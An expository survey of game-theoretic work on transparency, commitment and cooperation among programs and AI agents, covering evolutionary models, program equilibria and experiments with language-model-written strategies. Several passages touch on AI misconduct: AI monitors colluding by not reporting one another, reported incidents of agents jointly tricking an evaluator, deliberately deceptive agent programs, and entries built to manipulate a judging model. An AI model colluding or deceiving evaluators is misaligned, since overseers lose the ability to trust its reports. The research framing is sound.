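In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's dispositions into programs and entered them in a tournament of games including the Prisoner's Dilemma. His moral robots did better than their amoral competitors. Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that the Prolog programs could recognise each other's strategies, so the robots could cooperate in a single encounter without any prospect of future dealings.

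Danielson thought that Gauthier's conditional cooperator passed up easy gains. If an opponent will cooperate whatever happens, a rational agent can defect and earn 3 instead of 2. He therefore proposed the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation depends on its own. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains for it.

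If a fraction u of the population cooperates unconditionally, a reciprocal cooperator earns u more per encounter on average than a conditional cooperator, because it gains an extra 1 from each unconditional cooperator. An agent that becomes legible by showing that it cooperates earns 2 from a conditional cooperator but −1 from a reciprocal cooperator, unless it can also show that it would have punished defection.

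Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson argued in defence that conditional cooperators, by supporting unconditional ones, also support the maximisers that prey on them. Philipps finds this unacceptable as a moral principle, since it would recommend eliminating the weak to deprive the wicked of victims. He also doubts that reciprocal cooperation is always more rational, because bargaining takes time. He cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores succeeded partly because customers could rely on their prices without haggling.

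Reciprocal cooperators also have difficulty cooperating with each other. Each cooperates only with opponents that cooperate conditionally, and each knows that the other will exploit anyone who cooperates first. Philipps concludes that neither can safely do so. Both then earn 0, whereas a conditional cooperator earns 2 from a reciprocal one. If reciprocal cooperators make up a fraction v of the population, exploiting unconditional cooperators is worthwhile only if u is greater than 2v. Philipps suggests that, by default, two players following the same rule should cooperate, and notes that Danielson had already proposed a narrower version of this idea.

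Reciprocal cooperators also have to read more about their opponents, because they must establish how an opponent would respond to defection as well as to cooperation. Critch and colleagues mention PrudentBot, an earlier program with unlimited computing power that resembles DUPOC but runs an additional proof search so that it can defect against unconditional cooperators. They leave open whether a version with a limit on proof length is possible. One likely obstacle is that DUPOC defects against a defector because its proof search fails, and a proof of that failure may be too long to find.

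If the additional search lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 in every encounter, it is worthwhile only when more than a tenth of opponents are unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators may therefore be safe if they are rare or if the search lowers the payoff by a large amount.

### Whether transparency has to be assumed

Many critics thought Gauthier had simply assumed what makes cooperation possible, that people can see each other's dispositions. Mintoff cites half a dozen writers who discuss whether dispositions are as visible as the argument requires. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, observes that it would be best to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to act in one's own interests. Gauthier's argument therefore requires people to be too translucent to deceive others. In *Gauthier and Nash* (1988), the economist Ken Binmore took a rival approach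 to the social contract, assuming agents constrained only by rational self-interest. Such an agent would show its real disposition only if it had no better alternative.

Assuming complete transparency also creates a logical problem. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, notes that Gauthier considers only two of the possible dispositions. An agent could also cooperate with both conditional cooperators and maximisers, or only with maximisers. But adding these two leaves the original dispositions incomplete, because they don't specify how to respond to the new ones. Philipps shows that the possibilities multiply quickly, with 4 rules for responding to an opponent's move, 16 for responding to those rules, and 65,536 for responding to those 16.

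Wärneryd proves that no list of strategies can be complete if each strategy responds to every strategy on the list. From any such list, we can define a new strategy that responds to each listed strategy with the opposite of the move that the listed strategy makes against itself. The new strategy differs from every strategy on the list, so the list was incomplete. He credits Binmore and the economist Ariel Rubinstein with partly noticing the problem before him.

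This result rules out complete transparency among all conceivable strategies, but cooperation needs much less transparency than that. Program games avoid the problem by allowing only strategies that can be written as programs. Wärneryd instead lets players see only which class of strategies an opponent belongs to. In one of his examples, a class contains two strategies that both cooperate with members of the class, and one of them also cooperates with outsiders. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and each player only has to know how its opponent would treat a cooperator. This limited information also protects the unconditional cooperator from a reciprocal one, which can't tell the two strategies apart.

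The remaining question is what stops a defector from entering the cooperative class. The economist Robert Frank argued that evolution favoured physical signs that reliably reveal a person's disposition. The psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that involuntary facial expressions often give liars away supports this. Wärneryd is sceptical because if every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with one would do even better, and the sign would stop being reliable.

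Proofs can protect programs against green-beard mimics. A defector can copy a cooperator's documentation or coding style, but no sound proof system will prove that it cooperates. Its owner can still cheat by showing DUPOC one program and running another. With p = 0.9, r = 0.5 and c = 0.5, legible cooperation remains worthwhile if this substitution succeeds less than a fifth of the time. Transparency therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but somebody has to build and pay for a way to verify that the running program is the one in the proof.

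Parfit also argued that even if it is in our interests to have a certain disposition, it need not be rational to act on it when the time comes. This objection too is weaker for programs, because a program cannot reconsider and its owner only has to choose which program to run. However, Parfit also noted that it could be in our interests to be disposed to carry out threats, and this applies to programs as well. An owner could use a proof to make a threat credible just as easily as a promise.

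Agents can therefore benefit from transparency where enough counterparts reward it, but the critics are right that Gauthier's condition doesn't explain how enough of them come to do so. Where nobody else is a conditional cooperator, an agent that becomes one loses c + q in every encounter. Better proofs can reduce q to zero but do not remove c.

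## Selection between transparent and opaque agents

Gauthier's condition determines whether legibility is an advantage in a population with a fixed makeup. In practice the makeup changes, because owners drop agents that earn little and copy agents that earn more. Evolutionary game theorists often model this with replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Under these dynamics, transparent agents can take over, die out or coexist with opaque ones, depending largely on how much payoff agents give up to make themselves legible and to read others.

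### Commitments that everyone can see

In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader moves first and a responder sees the move before replying. A responder that cares only about its payoff defects whatever the leader does. A leader who knows this also defects, and both earn 0. Another responder might dislike betraying a cooperator so much that it would rather cooperate and earn 2 than defect and earn 3. A leader who can see this preference cooperates, and both earn 2. This type of responder therefore spreads, even though selection depends only on payoffs, not on honesty.

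Economists call this line of work the evolution of preferences. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced it in 1992, separating the preferences that guide an agent's choices from the payoffs that determine how fast its type grows. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) showed that in nearly every game, an agent can gain by visibly pursuing something other than its own payoff, and that selection doesn't remove such agents.

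*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) varies the chance that players can see each other's preferences. If they always can, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. If they never can, it must play a Nash equilibrium, which in that game is mutual defection. Even a small chance of observation can make mutual defection unstable. A newcomer that defects unless it recognises its own kind earns as much as the incumbents when it meets them, and more when two newcomers recognise each other and cooperate.

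In these models, agents cannot hide their preferences or increase their payoffs by not observing the preferences of others. The later models let agents choose whether to reveal their preferences, whether to observe those of others, or both, and these choices can lower their payoffs.

### Cooperators that stop checking

Robert Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987) models cooperators and defectors who look different but take effort to tell apart. A cooperator who makes the effort can seek out another cooperator, while one who doesn't has to accept whoever comes along.

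Suppose that, with the standard payoffs, checking a partner lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.2. A cooperator who checks then earns 1.8, and one who doesn't earns 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when h is below about 93%. Above that level, cooperators stop checking, and defectors earn 1 more than cooperators and spread. Below it, cooperators check and deal only with each other, so defectors are left with one another and earn 0. The population settles at about 93% cooperators and 7% defectors.

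In Frank's model, defectors survive because cooperators become complacent about inspecting others when nearly everyone is honest. Making inspection easier reduces the number of defectors but doesn't eliminate them as long as inspection takes some effort. However, Frank's cooperators show their disposition without using any resources, whereas an AI agent may have to use resources to show its own.

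### When showing and reading both cost something

*Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* (Rtischev, 2016) models separate populations of leaders and responders, which meet at random to play games like the sequential one above. Responders are either transparent or opaque, and leaders either can or cannot read transparent responders. Being transparent reduces a responder's payoff by τ in every game, even if the leader can't read the responder. Being able to read transparent responders reduces a leader's payoff by μ in every game, even if the responder is opaque. Leaders with this ability can't read opaque responders, but they can tell that those responders are opaque.

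The only stable uniform population consists of leaders that don't read and opaque responders that always choose the highest payoff for themselves. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone in this population defects. A leader who became able to read would lose μ in payoff and learn nothing, because every responder is opaque. A responder who became transparent would lose τ without influencing any leader, because no leader reads.

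A population in which everybody is transparent and everybody reads doesn't last either. If all responders are known to be trustworthy, a leader can save μ by trusting them without reading. Once no leader reads, an opaque responder can defect and earn 3 instead of 2 − τ.

Rtischev also found a mixed population in which each type earns the same as its competitors, so the types' shares have no tendency to change. This population contains two kinds of leader and two kinds of responder. Trusting leaders cooperate with all responders without reading them, while readers cooperate only with transparent responders. Transparent responders return cooperation, while opaque responders always defect. The table lists the leader's payoff and then the responder's.

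| | Transparent responder | Opaque responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting leader** | 2, 2 − τ | −1, 3 |
| **Reader** | 2 − μ, 2 − τ | −μ, 0 |

Let m be the share of leaders who read and t the share of responders who are transparent. The shares follow from two conditions:

- Both kinds of responder earn the same. A transparent responder always earns 2 − τ, and an opaque one earns 3 from each trusting leader, or 3(1 − m) on average. Setting these equal gives m = (1 + τ)/3.
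- Both kinds of leader earn the same. A reader averages 2t − μ, and a trusting leader averages 2t − (1 − t). These are equal when 1 − t = μ, so t = 1 − μ.

If both costs are 0.2, 40% of leaders read and 80% of responders are transparent. Rtischev's general formula for the share of readers, in his Proposition 6, becomes (1 + τ)/3 here. The 1 is what a responder gains by betraying a trusting leader, and the 3 is what a responder gains from being trusted rather than found out. His formula for the opaque share is μ divided by what a leader loses by trusting an opaque responder, which is 1 here. Both formulas agree with the calculation above.

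The share of transparent responders depends on the cost of reading and not on the cost of showing, because each side's mix has to make the other side indifferent. Reading spares a leader a loss of 1 whenever it meets an opaque responder, so leaders are indifferent to reading when the opaque share equals its cost, μ. If the cost of showing rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the transparent share stays at 80% but the share of readers rises from 40% to 50%, because opaque responders have to be caught more often for transparent responders to do equally well. If instead the cost of reading falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the transparent share rises to 90% and the share of readers stays at 40%.

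In the mixed population, leaders earn 1.4 on average and responders earn 1.8, while both earn 0 in the uniform population. Both agents cooperate in 80% of encounters. The responder exploits a trusting leader in 12%, and a reader and an opaque responder both defect in the remaining 8%.

### Why the mixture keeps moving

If a population starts away from 80% transparent responders and 40% readers, the two shares cycle around those values without settling. When more than 80% of responders are transparent, reading isn't worth its cost and readers decline. Once readers fall below 40%, opaque responders earn more than transparent ones and spread. When the transparent share drops below 80%, reading becomes worthwhile again and readers increase. Once readers exceed 40%, transparent responders spread again.

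Under replicator dynamics, the product

m^(1+τ) × (1 − m)^(2−τ) × t^(1−μ) × (1 − t)^μ

stays constant along each path, so the population returns to where it began. Suppose it starts with 40% readers and 99% transparent responders, and both costs are 0.2. The share of readers falls to about 17%, and transparency later drops to about 35%. Readers then climb to about 66% before transparency returns to 99%. Rtischev notes that the average shares over a complete cycle equal those of the mixed rest point.

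Frank's population settles because his cooperators decide whether to look based on the current number of defectors. In Rtischev's model, reading is an inherited trait that takes generations to spread. If his leaders could change their reading policy at once, the transparent share would move towards 80% from above or below. Owners of AI agents can probably adjust faster than an inherited trait spreads, but a firm that has dismantled its verification system because fraud was rare may need time to rebuild it.

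Wide swings are risky in a small population because a type that becomes rare may disappear by chance. If readers disappeared, opaque defectors would displace the transparent responders. Trusting leaders would then lose 1 in every encounter, and leaders that always defect would replace them.

Escaping that state takes a critical mass of readers and transparent agents. Rtischev's Proposition 7 describes another rest point, where some leaders read and the rest defect without reading. There, transparency is worth its cost τ only if the share of leaders that read, m, exceeds τ/2, and reading is worth its cost μ only if the share of responders that are transparent, t, exceeds μ/2. When both costs are 0.2, both traits grow if each share is above 10% and shrink if each is below 10%. If one share is above 10% and the other below, the outcome depends on how far each is from the threshold. A few transparent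 agents entering a market of opaque defectors would therefore fail, even though both sides would profit if there were more of them. A developer large enough to supply both the readers and the transparent agents could get past the threshold on its own.

### Who gains from the mixture

Selection can preserve the ability to read other agents even when that ability makes readers as a group poorer. Rtischev applies the model to the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Without reading, proposers offer the minimum and responders accept it. A transparent responder can instead commit to refusing anything less than almost the whole sum. Suppose the sum is 100, the smallest worthwhile gain is 1, and reading and being transparent each cost 0.5. At the mixed rest point, about 0.5% of proposers read and about 99.5% of responders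 are transparent. The other proposers offer 99 to everyone because nearly all responders would refuse less.

Each proposer that reads gains by finding the occasional opaque responder who would accept 1, but proposers as a whole would be better off if none of them could read. The total falls only by τ, so transparency here mostly transfers money from one side to the other.

In the Trust Game, transparency also creates wealth. An investor can hand over a resource that a worker will multiply, and the worker decides how much to return. Opaque workers return nothing, so if all workers are opaque, nobody invests. Suppose the resource is worth 100, the worker triples it, transparent workers promise to return 110, and the abilities to read and to be transparent cost 5 each. At the mixed rest point, 38% of investors read and 95% of workers are transparent. Investors average 104.5, compared with 100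 if they keep the resource, and workers average 185 instead of nothing. Workers get nearly all of the gain because they are the ones who commit to a return.

In Rtischev's model, a responder can reveal how it really decides or reveal nothing, but it cannot show a false way of deciding, an important simplification that he acknowledges.

### Eight programs that can read one another

Duclaux and colleagues studied selection among programs that prove or simulate what their opponents will do. They used the standard payoffs and eight programs. Two of them always make the same move, one cooperating and the other defecting. DUPOC and CUPOD search for proofs, and the other four simulate their opponents:

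- TitForTatBot treats its opponent as the opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator.
- DBot defects against programs that would cooperate with an unconditional defector, and cooperates with the rest.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector.
- EBot first rejects anyone who would cooperate with an unconditional defector. It then cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

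Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random and ran replicator dynamics on each. Every run ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium. In 955 runs, the survivors were DUPOC, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator. DUPOC survived in every run and made up at least 15% of the population.

The payoffs show why the other survivors depend on DUPOC. An unconditional defector earns 3 from an unconditional cooperator and 0 from the other two survivors, so it can enter once unconditional cooperators exceed two thirds of the population. OBot earns 2 from an unconditional cooperator, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC. If unconditional cooperators make up two thirds of the population, OBot can enter once TitForTatBot exceeds two ninths, so DUPOC must make up at least one ninth to keep OBot out. Duclaux and colleagues found that DUPOC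 is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

The result is fairly robust to the choice of programs. All 1,000 populations also reached full cooperation with libraries of seven and twelve programs. With a library of ten, 97.5% did. That library includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, so defectors gain from playing against it and DUPOC does not. When the simulation assumed the other possible answer to the unsettled question about proof lengths, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation, and the rest were still defecting when it ended.

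None of these programs loses payoff by reading others or being readable. DUPOC and the unconditional cooperator both earn 2 in a cooperative population, so if proof search reduced its payoff, DUPOC would lose ground to the free-riding unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceeded roughly two thirds of the population, defectors could return. The same lack of vigilance sustains defectors in Frank's and Rtischev's models.

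### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also give the programs imperfect information about one another. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be, with higher probabilities for those more like the actual opponent. It cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least a set threshold, which the paper calls caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance, given this information, that it is facing one of those opponents.

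The transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Identifying one program out of eight takes three bits (the answers to three yes-or-no questions), so a transparency of 0.48 supplies about 1.4 bits on average. Duclaux and colleagues measured behavioural resemblance by how often two programs make the same move against the same opponents, and syntactic resemblance by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

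| Caution | Behavioural resemblance | Syntactic resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural resemblance and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and cooperate in about a fifth of encounters. The existence of a single threshold depends on the assumption about proof lengths. Under the alternative assumption, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but it can also appear at low transparency and disappear at intermediate levels.

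Such a threshold affects how much of its resources an agent should devote to transparency. If readers have a caution of 0.8, raising transparency from 0 to 0.4 gains nothing, while raising it from 0.47 to 0.48 increases the payoff from 0 to 2. An agent without the resources to reach the threshold is better off devoting none to transparency.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

Disclosure is worthless if each player can always swap its program for a lookalike that makes any move the player chooses. Duclaux and colleagues call such swaps undetectable deviations.

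Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's move isn't its best reply to the other's move. That player could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes the best reply. The opponent would receive the same information and make the same move, so the player would earn more, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. Both moves must therefore be best replies to each other, as in the ordinary game.

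This requires every appearance to be shared by at least two programs, one for each move. The eight programs in the experiments all look slightly different at any transparency above zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Cooperation still fails below the threshold because the differences are too small to change what a cautious reader does. An agent may therefore gain nothing from disclosure even when its cheating would be detectable in principle.

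Duclaux and colleagues take the point of view of a designer who controls what each program can observe. That designer may want less cooperation. For example, some safety schemes have AI systems check one another's work, and the systems could defeat these schemes by agreeing not to report each other. Mutual cooperation there is collusion, and a designer could discourage it by keeping transparency below the threshold. But transparency carries no penalty in these experiments, and no program can choose its own level. The results therefore indicate how much transparency cooperation needs, but not whether competing agents would choose that much.

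### Seeing a move instead of a policy

Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, simulated the evolution of strategies in repeated games where each player had some chance of seeing its partner's current move before choosing its own. Visibility increased cooperation in a coordination game but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

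A visible policy includes the response to defection, so a player who reads it can see that defecting won't benefit it. A visible move includes no such response, so a player who has already seen its partner cooperate can defect for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and the partner can retaliate only in a later round. This suggests that an AI agent is safer publishing its decision rule than letting a rival watch its decisions as they happen.

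### Counterfeit legibility

If readers reward a sign of cooperation, defectors have a reason to copy it. The economist Arthur Robson (1990) described in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* how such a sign could arise in a population of defectors. A mutant gives a signal that nobody else gives, a "secret handshake", cooperates with anyone who returns it and defects against everyone else. Under the standard payoffs, if a share x of the population does this, each of them earns 2x while the ordinary defectors earn 0. If signaling doesn't reduce their payoff, the mutants can spread from any starting number. If it reduces their payoff by c per encounter, they need a share of more than c/2.

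The handshake stops working once an agent fakes it. A mimic that gives the signal and then defects earns 3x, more than any honest signaller, so mimics spread until the signal is no longer informative. Wärneryd's objection to green beards rests on the same weakness.

We can add mimics to Rtischev's mixed population to see how convincing a fake has to be. Suppose a mimic pays as much as a transparent responder to look transparent, always defects, and fools a reader with probability f. It earns 3 from trusting leaders and 3f on average from readers. At costs of 0.2, it earns more than the honest responders if f exceeds one sixth. If faking cost nothing, any f above zero would be enough. The cost of faking therefore matters as much as how convincing the fake is, and a sign that is costly to fake, such as a checked proof, protects honest agents better than one that is merely costly to show.

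### Choosing partners

So far the agents have mostly met at random and defended themselves by defecting. They may do better by refusing to deal with agents they distrust, as Frank's cooperators do. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability a, and otherwise meets someone at random. Even a cooperator that never defects then earns 3[a + (1 − a)r] − 1, where r is the share of cooperators, while a defector earns 3(1 − a)r. The difference is 3a − 1, so the cooperator does better if a is more than one third, however few cooperators there are. If being readable lowers the cooperator's payoff by 0.5 per encounter, a must exceed one half.

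Selective matching therefore removes the need for a critical mass, as long as cooperators can find one another. In *Translucency, Assortation, and Information Pooling*, Kai Spiekermann (2007) showed that cooperators who judge strangers only slightly better than chance can still exclude defectors if they pool their judgements by voting. For example, if each of 11 cooperators is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time.

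This calculation assumes that the voters make mistakes independently. Eleven agents built on the same language model would probably misjudge the same strangers, so a mimic that fooled one would fool most of the others, and their vote would add little to a single agent's judgment.

Selection then acts on opaque agents through exclusion. An opaque cooperator is shut out along with the defectors, so it has a reason to become legible even if no one retaliates against it.

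### Programs written by language models

Experiments with real code have been less encouraging than the theory. In an open tournament in 2013, entrants submitted programs that received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the three best programs ignored it and moved at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models may be better at analysing code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several of them 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator.

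The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 87.6% of the programs correctly. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomise. If a reader mistook conditional cooperators for defectors 15.8% of the time, the error rate on the renamed code, and mistook defectors for conditional cooperators equally often, Gauthier's condition would require about 12% of the population to be conditional cooperators when legibility is free, and about 48% when it costs 0.5.

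That estimate is probably optimistic for dealings between rivals. The obfuscation removed names but left each program's structure intact, and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader. A designer with something to hide could make the structure misleading too. The test also measured how programs treat an unconditional cooperator, not whether they would punish a defector.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had an open model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against one another over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, the model could read its opponent's last program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs mainly intended to mislead. They did not substantially outperform their opponents, although the honest agents lost a moderate amount to both other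 types.

The outcome of selection depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain payoff maximisers displaced both types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that honest agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because simple, reciprocal programs work there, whereas the Coin Game needs strategies that are harder to write as code. Over the rounds, programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more complicated in the Coin Game. Selection may therefore favour readable designs only in tasks that don't reward complexity.

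The programs also examined their opponent's code most in the first round and later relied mainly on the history of play. An earlier study, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), found that agents trained by reinforcement learning didn't learn to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other. All of these experiments required transparency, so no opaque agent could enter.

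### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced the code with short texts. Each player submits one describing how it will treat others, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tournament, reads both players' texts and decides what each will do. One player controls a sum of 60 and either splits it equally or keeps it all, and then the roles reverse. Payoffs grow more slowly than the amount received, so receiving one share makes up for giving away about five, compared with three under the standard payoffs.

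The winner among nine strategies shared only with players who would share with it. The purely selfish strategy came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Because a player loses little by giving and gains much by receiving, a strategy loses about five times as much when it is misread as selfish as when it misreads another player. Glass calls a strategy legible if others classify it in line with its behaviour. Language models can recognise the same policy in different words, which CliqueBot cannot do, but they sometimes misclassify a cooperative strategy.

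Glass also examined how a cooperative population could keep out unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit. One strategy refuses to share with anyone who supports exploiters. Glass proves that a single such strategy can be enough to make unconditional cooperators earn less than a group of conditional cooperators. Another strategy protects unconditional cooperators by treating each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator. Exploiting unconditional cooperators is then profitable only if they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one. The two strategies refuse to share with each other, because each punishes conduct that the other requires.

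Every strategy in the tournament was visible and honestly described. When *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* announced the contest, a commenter predicted that the most successful entries would be designed to manipulate the language model that read them, whatever the opponent's strategy said. The organiser replied that he reviewed entries by hand and rejected clear attempts at manipulation. He also banned secret handshakes. Competing agents in an open market would have no such referee unless they set one up and paid for it.

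## Designs that make legibility cheap

Agents that deal with strangers need a way to check one another without a referee. Designers have proposed wrapping an unreadable agent in a small verifiable program, running the other agent's program, measuring how similar two agents are, supplying proofs or hardware certificates, and disclosing information only to counterparts that commit to an agreement. These designs reduce different disadvantages of legibility and have different requirements.

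### A verified layer around an unreadable agent

An owner could build the transparent routine proposed in the 2012 LessWrong exchange as a separate program, or commitment layer, between the agent and its counterpart:

1. The owner writes and publishes a short program that decides what the agent's side does in the deal. It might be a DUPOC that controls one payment.
2. The agent, which may be a language model that nobody understands, does everything else, such as finding partners and proposing terms.
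3. The layer carries out a proposal only if it meets the published conditions.
4. The counterpart verifies the layer and doesn't need to understand the agent.

The proof can be short because it treats the agent's output as arbitrary text. If the layer's code releases a payment only after delivery, that rule holds whatever the model writes.

A layer avoids most of the loss of capability, because the agent keeps its usual design for the tasks it performs alone. It also takes little effort to read. As with the charity's donation code, its effect on bargaining depends on whether the conditions reveal the agent's valuation or only a fixed rule.

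Nothing in the layer's code stops the agent from acting outside the layer. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a general form of this obstacle, in which a player must show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. In a deal over money or data, the owner can give the layer sole control of whatever changes hands. The layer alone holds the key that authorises payments, and the counterpart ignores any instruction without the layer's signature. Smart contracts, programs on a shared ledger that carry out their own terms, work this way for digital assets.

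The agent could still harm the counterpart in ways the deal doesn't cover. It could pay a supplier as promised and then pass the supplier's designs to a rival. To prevent this, the owner would have to route all the agent's messages through the layer. The layer would then have to judge what each message reveals, so it would no longer be a short program. Capable agents may also look for gaps in whatever constrains them. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator.

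Where the layer can't block an action, it may be able to make the action unprofitable. Suppose the agent can gain 1 by cheating outside the layer, the counterpart can prove this with probability v, and the layer then hands over the agent's deposit of d. Cheating is unprofitable if vd is greater than 1. If v is 1/4, the deposit must exceed 4, which is twice what either side earns from mutual cooperation under the standard payoffs.

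### Running the other program

A reader that can't prove anything about a program may still be able to run it. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program based on this idea, which he later called the ε-grounded Fair Bot:

```
Grounded FairBot, given the other player's program:
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the other program against Grounded FairBot
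        and make the same move
```

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When two copies of the program meet, one runs the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Eventually a copy cooperates without running its opponent, and every copy before it in the chain makes the same move, so both players cooperate.

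The value of ε can't be too high, because a defector benefits whenever the program cooperates outright. Suppose the other player's program cooperates with probability x. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Under the standard payoffs, a player gains 3 if the other side cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the other player averages

3[ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x

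If ε is below 2/3, the other player's payoff increases with x, so they do best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is above 2/3, always defecting earns 3ε, which is more than 2. Two copies therefore form a program equilibrium only if ε is at most 2/3.

A lower ε requires more computation. Let N be the average number of runs that one player's program sets off, including its own. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another run, which sets off N runs on average, including itself. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, each player's program sets off 20 runs on average.

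Owners therefore have to balance the cost of these runs against losses to defectors. Grounded FairBot loses an average of ε to a program that always defects. If half its opponents are copies, half are defectors and each run costs 0.0001, the best ε is about 0.01, and run costs and losses to defectors together average about 0.01 per encounter. If each run costs 0.01, the best ε and the average total loss are both about 0.1. The design suits small programs better than large language models, whose runs are expensive.

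Running a program requires no understanding of how it works, so this design avoids the capability cost. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proofs may be infeasible for a large neural network, but a reader can still run the network. Programs that behave the same way also receive the same treatment, however they are written.

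The reader needs access to the other program, which must be unable to tell a test run from a real negotiation, as in black-box testing. Unrestricted access also weakens the agent's bargaining position. With such access to a buyer's agent, a seller needs only seven runs to find a price limit between 0 and 100 to within 1, by testing 50 first and halving the range each time. The agent's owner could restrict the number of runs or the questions the seller may ask.

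### Which outcomes simulation can support

Grounded FairBot doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program runs the other two unless it cooperates outright, and the probability ε of cooperating outright is below one half, new runs start faster than outright cooperation ends them. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of the process ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05.

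Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion and works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but it fails when a player has to punish a particular cheater. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, the first player can take money from either of the other two and give it to the other. If a simulation shows the second player defecting, the first can't tell whether the second is cheating or punishing the third for cheating.

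Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program choose its place in an imaginary repeated game before it runs anything:

1. The program counts how many random numbers it draws before one falls below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If T is zero, the program makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, for each earlier round. It places them in those rounds by removing numbers from the start of the random sequence it gives them.
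4. It chooses its move from the resulting history, so it can see who defected first.

Every run belongs to an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process finishes. For small ε, the average number of runs is infinite, but many of them are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the average running time is finite.

When all the programs draw on the same random numbers, they can support any average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Without shared random numbers this is no longer true. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold:

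- If all three cooperate, they receive 10 each.
- A pirate who defects takes 14, and the cooperators get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two in a fixed order get 14.
- A pirate can hire a lawyer instead. If two pirates do so, everybody gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program uses a private random number to defect three quarters of the time. The other two simulate it with their own random numbers, so each sees it defect three quarters of the time, but not always on the same occasions. Both hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If the other two respond by defecting, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that learn about one another only by running one another can sustain the equal split.

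This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, whatever the other does. For games where each player's move adds fixed amounts to the payoffs in this way, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can support every outcome that players choosing independently could reach, again provided that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to.

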